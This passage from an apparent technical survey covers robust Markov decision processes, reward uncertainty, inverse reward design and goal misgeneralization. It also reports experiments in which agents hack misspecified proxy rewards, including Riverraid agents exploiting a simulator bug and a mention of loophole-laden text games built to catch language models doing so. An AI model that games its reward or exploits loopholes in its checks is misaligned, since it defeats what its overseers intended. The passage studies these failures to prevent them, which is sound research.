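The same thing happens whenever a few shared causes drive many transition probabilities, as they do in models of a patient's health. Some uncertainty sets link the states and still allow planning backwards. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes several, including one for a planner who believes that the probabilities are related across only some of the states, though using it requires knowing which states share a cause.

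### Uncertain rewards as a penalty on the policy

Uncertainty about rewards turns out to be easier to handle than uncertainty about transitions. Derman and colleagues proved that, when only the rewards are uncertain, the planner can replace the minimisation with a penalty. Suppose that in each state the list of rewards for the available actions may differ from the nominal list $R_0$ by at most α in Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences). The worst-case value of a policy then satisfies

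$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[R_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \alpha\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert .$$

The norm $\lVert \pi_s \rVert$ is 1 when the policy always takes the same action and falls as the policy spreads probability across more actions, so the penalty favours hedging.

A one-step example with two actions shows why. The nominal rewards are 1 and 0.9, and α is 0.5. If the agent always takes the first action, nature can cut that action's reward by the full 0.5, leaving the agent with 0.5. If the agent instead takes the first action with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7, its nominal average is 6.7/7, or about 0.957. The norm of the policy is √(16 + 9)/7 = 5/7, so the penalty is about 0.357 and the agent is guaranteed 0.6. Nature's best reply to this mixture lowers the first reward by 0.4 and the second by 0.3, making both 0.6. No other mixture guarantees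 more. If the nominal rewards are correct, this mixture earns about 4% less than always taking the first action.

The result depends on the shape of the set of possible rewards. In the example, the total error across both rewards is limited, so a larger error in one leaves less for the other. If each reward could independently be wrong by up to 0.5, the first action would guarantee 0.5 and the second 0.4, and mixing them would guarantee less than choosing the first alone.

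Many reinforcement learning algorithms already include a term of this general kind, such as a bonus for acting randomly (an entropy bonus) or a penalty for straying from an earlier policy. Derman and colleagues worked out which reward uncertainty each of these terms corresponds to, which gives one explanation of why they help in practice. But the uncertainty sets for the standard terms change with the policy, so adding an entropy bonus doesn't amount to protecting against one fixed list of rewards that a designer might have in mind.

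When the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty grows to

$$\big(\alpha + \beta\,\gamma\,\lVert v \rVert\big)\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert ,$$

where β is the allowed error in the transition probabilities. The new term contains the values themselves, because a mistake about where an action leads costs more when more is at stake in the places it might lead. This makes the problem harder, and the convergence proof for the fast algorithm based on this penalty holds only when β is small. On a grid of 25 states with γ = 0.9, it has to be below about 0.022.

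The saving in computing time can be large. On such a grid, Derman and colleagues needed 0.008 seconds to evaluate a policy ordinarily, 0.02 seconds with the penalty, and 54.8 seconds when a solver had to find the worst case at every step. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui had claimed robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". Their result concerned how computation grows with problem size for sets with a particular statistical shape, so a solver can still be slow on a small grid. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Derman, Men and colleagues extended the penalty method to agents that learn by trial and error without a model of the environment.

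### Planning against every reward that fits the proxy

A ball around the nominal reward treats all errors of the same size alike. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead let the true reward be any function that has a stated correlation ρ with the proxy. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they measure this correlation under a reference policy. The learned policy then has to do well under the worst such function. This uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the correlation constrains the rewards in all states jointly.

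The minimisation still has an exact solution. Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for the true reward. In the worst case, a policy π improves on the reference policy by

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}.$$

The first term is the gain in proxy reward, reduced because the proxy is only partly right. The quantity χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. Subtracting the squared proxy gain removes the part of this movement that the proxy accounts for, and the penalty applies to the rest.

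For example, suppose the reference policy divides the delivery robot's time equally among four streets, the proxy scores +1 in two of them and −1 in the other two, and ρ = 0.6. A policy that divides its time equally between the two good streets gains 1 in proxy reward. It departs from the reference policy only in ways that raise proxy reward, so its guaranteed improvement is 0.6. A policy that spends all its time in one good street also gains 1, but its χ² is 3, so its guarantee is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53. This policy could do worse than the reference policy because the true reward could be very low in that street and correspondingly high in the other good street without any change in the correlation.

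Liu and colleagues compare their method with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed as a remedy for reward hacking. Like their method, ORPO maximises proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. But ORPO penalises all such movement, so it would penalise the policy that divides its time between the two good streets for a risk that doesn't exist under the assumption.

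The comparison covers five simulated tasks: cars merging onto a motorway, lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model answering prompts. In the language model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. In the table, a copy of the reference policy would score 0 in every column. The worst-case figures exclude situations that the experimenters identified as never visited by the reference policy.

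| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merging | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The last two columns favour the worst-case method in every row, sometimes by a very large margin, but they measure the quantity it was trained to raise. The results for true reward are more mixed. In the pandemic task, ORPO scored below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whereas the worst-case method did not. On motorway merging, tomatoes and the language model, the worst-case method's improvement was between a quarter and a third smaller than ORPO's. The comparison somewhat favours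 ORPO, because its users chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which nobody can do in a real application.

Every number in the last column is negative. The reference policy scores exactly zero by the same formula, so a perfect optimiser would never return anything lower, and the training must not have reached the best policy. The negative scores also mean that none of these policies was guaranteed to beat the reference policy. All five did beat it on the true reward the experimenters had in mind, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

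The user also has to supply ρ, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. On motorway merging, 0.3 and 0.4 gave more true reward than the reference policy, and the other seven gave less. In the pandemic task, only the values from 0.7 upwards worked. In both tasks, the value with the best worst-case score, which can be found without knowing the true reward, was one of those that worked. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that there is no principled way to choose ρ. They suggest having people score a sample of situations by the true objective, computing the correlation in the sample, and setting ρ to the lower end of its confidence interval.

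### Removing differences that don't affect behaviour

Uncertainty sets for rewards contain many duplicates. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping can look far apart by any measure of distance and still make the same behaviour optimal. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) removes these duplicates before training.

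In their example, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state. Each action's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty set is a square. Adding the same amount to both rewards favours neither action, so only the difference between them affects behaviour. The square can therefore be reduced to a line of differences from −1 to 1. An algorithm that uses noisy estimates to search the whole square for the worst reward can waste much of its effort moving along diagonals, where the difference stays the same.

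Under a single reward, adding the same constant to every policy's return doesn't change which policy is best. In a worst-case problem it can, because the constant may differ from one reward in the set to another. For example, if we subtracted the second action's reward from both actions' rewards, the second action would always be worth 0 and the first could be worth as little as −1. A cautious planner would then prefer the second action, although the original square treats the two alike. Liu, Summa and colleagues avoid this by requiring the potential to be zero at the start, so that any reward that shaping removes at one step is restored at another and every policy keeps its total return. They prove that the best worst-case value then stays the same.

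The method therefore can't offer a better guarantee than ordinary reward-robust training, but it can help training get closer to the existing guarantee. In a small grid world with an explicit adversary, a persistent share of the standard adversary's updates went in directions that didn't affect behaviour. Removing the duplicates brought that share close to zero, and the trained policy had a clearly higher worst-case return.

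For larger tasks, the method relies on the link between robustness and penalties. A neural network learns which shaping term to subtract from the reward, and a standard algorithm then trains the policy with an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The experimenters tested the method on eight tasks: five with simulated bodies and reaching arms, two Atari games, and one with a robot hand and a pen. On every task it scored higher than the same algorithm without the subtraction, by 9% to 108%. These scores use the original, undisturbed reward, so they are evidence of better training but not yet of robustness.

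A separate test disturbed the reward during training, so that walking backwards could be rewarded as well as walking forwards, and scored the resulting policies by the original reward. On a two-legged walker, the standard method scored about 2,860 with no disturbance and −260 with a large one. The new method scored about 3,390 and −188. Although the new method did better under the large disturbance, neither policy was useful there. When the experimenters restored the subtracted shaping in stages, the score fell at every stage, which supports their explanation of the improvement.

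Differences other than shaping can also be irrelevant to behaviour, and Liu, Summa and colleagues name some of them as future work. One is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. It would be unwise to remove this difference the way shaping is removed, because on Skalse and Abate's grid, two rewards that differed in this way made opposite actions optimal once the floor was dry.

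### When caution protects the wrong objective

A planner that is robust only to changes in the transitions takes the reward as given, so if the reward is wrong, more robustness can make matters worse. In the robot and table example, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step of contact and γ = 0.8, the bumping route is worth 0.6 and the slippery route is worth 0.8 − 1.8p, where p is the chance of slipping. On the laboratory floor, where p = 0.1, the slippery route is worth 0.62, so an ordinary planner takes it, as the designers intended. A robust planner that allows for any p from 0.05 to 0.15 values the slippery route at its worst case, 0.53, which is less than 0.6, so it drives into the table on every floor in that range. On those same floors, the ordinary planner's policy reaches the goal without contact at least 85% of the time.

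The designers could also put the reward in the uncertainty set, which works for the floors in this example. If the penalty could be anything from 0.2 to 10, the worst case is a penalty of 10 on the wettest floor. The bumping route is then worth −9.2 and the slippery one −6.82, so the robot goes back to the slippery route. But if the floors can be wetter, with p up to 0.25, the robot chooses the bumping route whatever range of penalties the designers allow. They thought to vary only the penalty per step of contact, and no value of it expresses what they want on such a floor.

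The correlated-proxy experiments tested the same weakness. Liu, Sun and Zheng built a version of their method that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that can't be negative. Narrowing the possible rewards in this way gave the only positive guarantees in the study: an improvement of at least 0.20 on the reference policy for motorway merging and 0.65 for the pandemic. However, the features came from the proxy. The true motorway reward counted commuting time where the proxy had speed, and the true pandemic reward included a political cost that the proxy left out. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

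Sets that don't list features avoid this problem, which is probably the defenders' best reply. The general version of the method allows for any true reward with the right correlation, including one that depends on things nobody has named. Its worst-case scores on the two tasks were −0.06 and −1.11, both before and after the features changed. But these scores are negative, so the method did not guarantee any improvement in either case.

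Defenders can also argue that such a planner should avoid anything the reference policy never encountered. The correlation doesn't limit how bad the reward could be there, so a robot whose reference policy had crossed only grass and dirt would have strong reason to avoid lava. In practice, the robot has to recognise that lava is new. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a neural network to detect unfamiliar situations, and it never flagged any in the pandemic and insulin tasks, though they say it may have missed rare ones. Avoidance also requires somewhere familiar to go, and a large enough change in the environment can leave nowhere familiar.

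The set usually includes everything within some distance of an estimate from data. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* refines this with a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so that the planner doesn't have to treat everything inside a single boundary as equally credible. These methods handle estimation error well, but environment shift is a different problem. If a robot has slipped 40 times in 400 crossings, a 95% interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. After 10,000 crossings at the same rate, the interval narrows to 0.094 to 0.106. If the owner then polishes the floor and the chance rises to 0.2, both intervals are wrong, and the planner with more data allows less room for the change.

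Designers can make the set wider than the data require, and the amount of reward this sacrifices depends on how well the training works. In the example with two actions, hedging reduced the nominal reward by 4%. On motorway merging, it gave a quarter less improvement than ORPO. When Liu, Sun and Zheng allowed for a correlation as low as 0.1 on that task, the policy earned much less true reward than the reference policy. In principle, a very cautious planner should fall back on copying the reference policy and do no worse than it, so the training probably failed on the harder problem.

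## Simulations in which the environment changes after training

A worst-case planner needs a set of rewards to plan against, which designers might choose by guessing a range of penalties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a method, inverse reward design, that computes this set from the reward the designers wrote and the environment they wrote it for. They tested it in simulation, where the experimenter writes both the intended objective and the proxy reward and can trace a drop in the intended score to a single change, such as new terrain.

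### Reading a reward as evidence

In the lava example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tries out rewards on a map of dirt and grass until one works. If the robot later encounters lava and takes that reward literally, it may drive through, because the designer never chose what value the reward should give lava.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a clue to the intended one. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy if optimising it in the training world produces good behaviour by the intended objective. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ the intended weights and $\tilde M$ the training world. Then

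$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature counts (steps on grass, steps on dirt and so on) of the trips that the robot would make in the training world if it optimised the proxy. The number β expresses how good the designer is. At β = 0 all proxies are equally likely, and when β is large the designer almost always picks one of the best.

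Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w, given the proxy:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_v\big)\,dv .$$

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and the integral runs over every proxy v that the designer could have written. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ stops the method from favouring a candidate reward merely because it gives many points to every possible trip. Such a candidate has a large numerator, but its normalising constant is just as large.

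The training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever proxy the designer writes, and the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor the normalising constant. If the robot initially believed that lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, independently of the other terrains, seeing the proxy does not change that belief. The robot does learn a good deal about grass, because many grass weights would have made the designer's proxy a poor choice.

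The normalising constant is hard to compute. There are infinitely many alternative proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out which trips it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative proxies, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. The second replaces the integral over proxies with one over trips:

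$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

With this change, the formula matches that of a common kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world under the proxy, then reasons as if it had watched an expert give β demonstrations of that behaviour. The approximation uses only the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, so the ambiguities that the transfer theorems describe remain.

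### Planning around what the designer never tested

The robot now has a range of plausible rewards, but it gains no caution from them if it maximises the average. With a weighted sum, that is the same as planning with the average weights. Suppose the short route to the target has six cells, one of them lava, and the long route has ten cells of dirt. Every cell costs 1 point, and a sample of plausible rewards adds −8, 0 or +8 for lava. The average addition is zero, so a planner that averages values the routes at −6 and −10 and crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the trip with the best worst case over the sampled weights:

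$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

The short route is now worth −14, and the robot goes round.

They also tried taking the minimum separately at each step, so that the worst reward could differ from one cell to the next. This is more pessimistic, for much the same reason that a rectangular set was too pessimistic about the two bridges, but it worked considerably better. When the minimum covers the whole trip, a single sampled reward has to assign low values to every risky kind of cell, and a small sample may not contain such a reward.

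The planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which trip has the best worst case. One option is to fix the value of the starting state at zero, but then the robot tends to stay put when the rewards conflict. Measuring each trip against the average feature counts from training worked best in tests, and the researchers think this is because the new maps usually allowed a trip much like those in training.

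### Four tests in Lavaland

The experimenters called their simulated world Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the designer had never needed to set a weight for lava. In the next, the robot had two sensors that each reported grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. A robot that follows the proxy reward literally may head for the lava. Inverse reward design takes into account that the designer could equally well have put the same weights on the other sensor, so the cautious planner goes to a target that both sensors confirm.

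These two tests are rather easy, since a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build a lava detector. In the two harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version of the designer used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a linear formula that predicted their values from the raw numbers. The other trained a classifier to sort cells into the three terrains and assigned the intended value to each predicted terrain.

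Inverse reward design substantially reduced entries into lava in the two easy tests and in the one with raw numbers. In the raw-number test, nothing in the robot's design mentioned lava, but many linear formulas fitted the three familiar terrains equally well, and some of them gave lava a low score, so a cautious planner avoided it. All the methods did worse in the test with the classifier. The classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the familiar terrains, so there was a fair chance that it labelled at least one as a target.

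No human wrote a reward in these experiments. The experimenters drew the proxies at random in the easy tests and fixed them in the hard ones. The method also requires knowing the training world and repeatedly solving planning problems in it, which is slow in anything larger than a grid. It is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of the given features, so if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no such sum would come close to the intended reward. It also assumes that designers' errors are random, but the practitioners Booth and colleagues observed made systematic ones.

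Caution has a price too. If the new terrain had been a pot of gold, the robot would have avoided it just as carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. (Whether a robot in service should reinterpret its reward at all is a separate dispute.)

### Getting more out of the designer

If one reward is evidence about the intended objective, several rewards are better evidence, and they don't have to agree. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment, then combine them by multiplying the likelihoods:

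$$P(w \mid \text{all the written rewards}) \propto P(w)\,L_1(w)\,L_2(w)\cdots L_N(w),$$

where $L_i(w)$ is the probability that the designer would write the reward for environment i if w were the intended one.

Suppose a designer writes one reward for a map of grass and gravel, with penalties of 2 points for grass and 1 for gravel, and another for a map of gravel and puddles, with penalties of 5 for gravel and 10 for puddles. Penalties of 2 for grass, 1 for gravel and 2 for puddles would explain both rewards, even though the two gravel penalties differ, because each reward is only meant to produce good trips on its own map.

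In the main studies, 30 workers from an online marketplace for small jobs tuned rewards for five grid maps, and 60 tuned them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, they took 51.4% less time when they could write a separate reward for each environment than when one reward had to work in all of them. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. Because some of this gain could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, the researchers also treated the single joint reward as evidence in the same way. This lowered its regret, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

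In further studies on grids, splitting had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, and roughly none when maps contained only two or all five. It saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower in all four cases. People took longest on maps where few rewards produced the right path, but these maps also led to lower regret later because they ruled out more of the other rewards.

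Participants saw the correct path on the screen and only had to find weights that reproduced it. This removed differences of taste between them, but also a large part of a real designer's job, which is deciding which path is correct.

Someone still has to think of the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program propose them. After each round the program has a range of plausible rewards, and it looks through candidate environments for the one where the designer's next reward would narrow that range most. In symbols, it picks the M that maximises

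$$H[w \mid \text{rewards so far}] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{rewards so far and the reward for } M]\big],$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An environment in which all the plausible rewards lead to the same trip teaches nothing, so the program tends to choose one where they lead to different trips.

In the test, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better reward functions than random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty. The current reward function led to a crash in one proposed scene, a fairly empty road with two other cars.

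He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments again led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as no collisions and no driving off the track. A test suite that only counted violations would have passed some of the scenes the experts rated as the clearest failures, in which the car narrowly missed another car but broke none of the rules.

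The search can only find what is in the available set of environments, so it cannot find lava unless someone has written lava into the simulator. The other cars in these scenes drove at constant speed, so the experiment did not test drivers who react.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

None of these tools helps when the reward is already correct. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the game CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin.

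Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in other ways. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training helped only gradually, and the agent relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Another agent was trained to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't distinguish between seeking the colour and seeking the shape, so it's debatable whether this agent made a mistake.

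An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a normally trained agent in *CoinRun* got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A script that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from dodging monsters and pits.

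They then applied an idea close to inverse reward design. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, and an algorithm compared what the agent saw with the rewarded scenes from training. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct reward, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard to judge whether it would find the correct candidates in a game where nobody knew them beforehand.

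### Training levels chosen by regret

Langosco and colleagues also showed that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem. That remedy requires somebody to know which proxy goal the agent might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that doesn't require this knowledge.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can lose a substantial amount of true reward. If the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but nearly all mazes with the cheese elsewhere are. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in 1% of levels, so its average return is within 0.01 of the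 best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it accepts any policy within 0.01 of it, the corner policy is an acceptable result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than this tolerance, some policy is acceptable in training but still pursues the proxy goal after deployment.

In the alternative, an adversary searches for training levels with high regret, where the agent gets much less reward than it could. It needs no information about corners to find them. The corner policy has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

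The theorem behind this is simplest when the agent can see the whole level. Some policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret is therefore at most ε under any mixture of levels, including mixtures that training never used. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound grows by the regret that no single policy can avoid.

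Choosing levels by low reward, as worst-case planners in robust MDPs do, would not work as well. An adversary that minimizes reward could keep choosing mazes where a wall blocks off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Regret is also zero there, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not choose them.

The experimenters built three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training, on randomly drawn levels, needed to produce the intended goal.

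| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of 1%, and some succeeded at smaller shares. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. A second, more flexible method also makes small random edits to the stored levels. The experimenters knew how to solve each maze, so they could compute exact regrets. When they gave these to the second method, it was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

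Outside a small maze, nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate regret. A common estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from its highest score there so far. In the world with keys and chests, this estimate was too low for distinguishing levels, which had ten keys and only three chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high score in them by luck. With this estimate, the more flexible method did worse than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that current estimates miss challenging levels. They propose an estimate that finds more of them, and its advantage grows with the size of the environment. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, and they leave open whether the new estimate is also better at exposing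 proxy goals.

The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary could not find any when their share was zero. When edits could move the cheese out of the corner, the method could prevent the failure even at a share of zero.

Percentages like these depend on the world and the training method, and the experimenter sets the share of distinguishing levels. In the first maze, a 1% share was too little for ordinary training. The owner of a delivery robot can't learn from these results how many real streets have the recipient somewhere other than the last house.

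Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. If the reward has no penalty for lava, the adversary may well present mazes full of lava, and the agent will learn to take the shortest path through them. The method would then train the agent more thoroughly on the designer's mistake.

### Nine rewards with known faults

Pan and colleagues studied how the effects of such mistakes change as agents become more capable. They wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies for each of four simulators: motorway traffic, a pandemic, the video game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy.

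| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | wrong weights | no |
| Traffic | penalty for changing lanes too small | wrong weights | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed in place of commuting time | wrong concept | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope too narrow | yes, abruptly |
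| Pandemic | cost of ill health too small | wrong weights | no |
| Pandemic | political cost left out | wrong concept | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | weight on movement too small | wrong weights | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | wrong concept | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | wrong concept | yes, gradually |

By this measure, one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four with the wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to support a general rule, and because the researchers invented the faults, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Whether a proxy does harm also depends on what kind of capability increases. The Riverraid proxy with the wrong weights looks harmless in the table, but when the researchers trained one agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

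Larger networks in the pandemic simulation learned to tighten restrictions early, before many people were visibly ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and the proxy measured only those two things. The true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people who could see no reason for it. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Better agents shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. A few agents exploited a bug in the simulator that froze the plane at the start of the level.

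Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could catch the bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector measured how differently an unknown policy acted from a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Later runs on the same simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the traffic, pandemic and insulin experiments with their own base policies for comparison. They trained five agents for each reward, and the table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

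| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three, training on the proxy produced much worse results than the base policy, while training on the true reward in the same simulator produced better ones. The agents could therefore do the task, and the difference in reward caused the failure. Such clean evidence is hard to get outside a simulation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to get similar evidence for language models by building known loopholes into text games, so that a program can check with certainty whether a model used one.

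In the insulin experiments, what counts as reward hacking depends on which reward the experimenter designates as the true one. Pan and colleagues used the cost of treatment to a patient who could barely afford it as the true reward, and the risk to health as the proxy. Larger networks kept patients safer but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved at the assumed prices of $0.32 per unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, making health the true reward and giving the proxy a strong preference for saving money. Both versions count as reward hacking by definition, though most people would probably regard the first outcome as an improvement in the patient's care.

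Laidlaw and colleagues also used the insulin simulator to compare ways of keeping an agent close to its base policy. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probability of each action. In the simulator, this penalty did not improve on the base policy. An agent can give slightly less insulin at every step, which hardly changes its action probabilities but eventually pushes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states the agent visits worked much better, reaching −47,600 with the best setting.

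Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same three simulators and the tomato-watering grid in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They point out that inverse reward design would not be justified here, because it assumes that the designer's proxy works nearly optimally in the environment it was written for, and these proxies already fail there.

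Their method keeps the proxy and learns a correction to add to it. It trains an agent on the current reward, then has a judge pick the better run in each of several pairs, with one run from this agent and one from a reference policy. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave the reward unchanged. If not, it favors lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one, on the theory that most exploitable proxies assign too much reward in some situations. It then trains a new agent and repeats the process.

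Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four environments. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method did significantly better in any of them, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. But a program judged the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who misjudge long runs. Most of these follow-up studies also rely on the same few simulators, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other tasks.

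Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also kept training agents on the repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the true reward stayed the same or improved. In the insulin simulation, it eventually began to fall again.

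## Experiments with trained opponents

The adversary that chose mazes by regret set up each level but did not interfere after that. In adversarial reinforcement learning more generally, researchers train one agent to make another fail, and it can interfere while the other is acting. It may disturb what the other agent observes, block or alter its actions, or change the dynamics, for example by pushing a robot as it walks. In a game, it can be the opponent.

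Researchers often freeze the agent under attack, known as the victim, before they train the opponent. The victim's choices then follow fixed probabilities, so for the opponent they are part of the environment, and looking for a weakness becomes an ordinary MDP. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the standard measure of weakness is exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

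where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average result of opponent π′ against policy π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum in a large game, but any opponent that someone manages to train gives a lower bound. In the board game Go, two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games, so an opponent that wins 97% proves an exploitability of at least 0.47.

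Go is a useful test because its reward is specified correctly. A program gets credit only for winning, which is what its designers want.

### Passing too early

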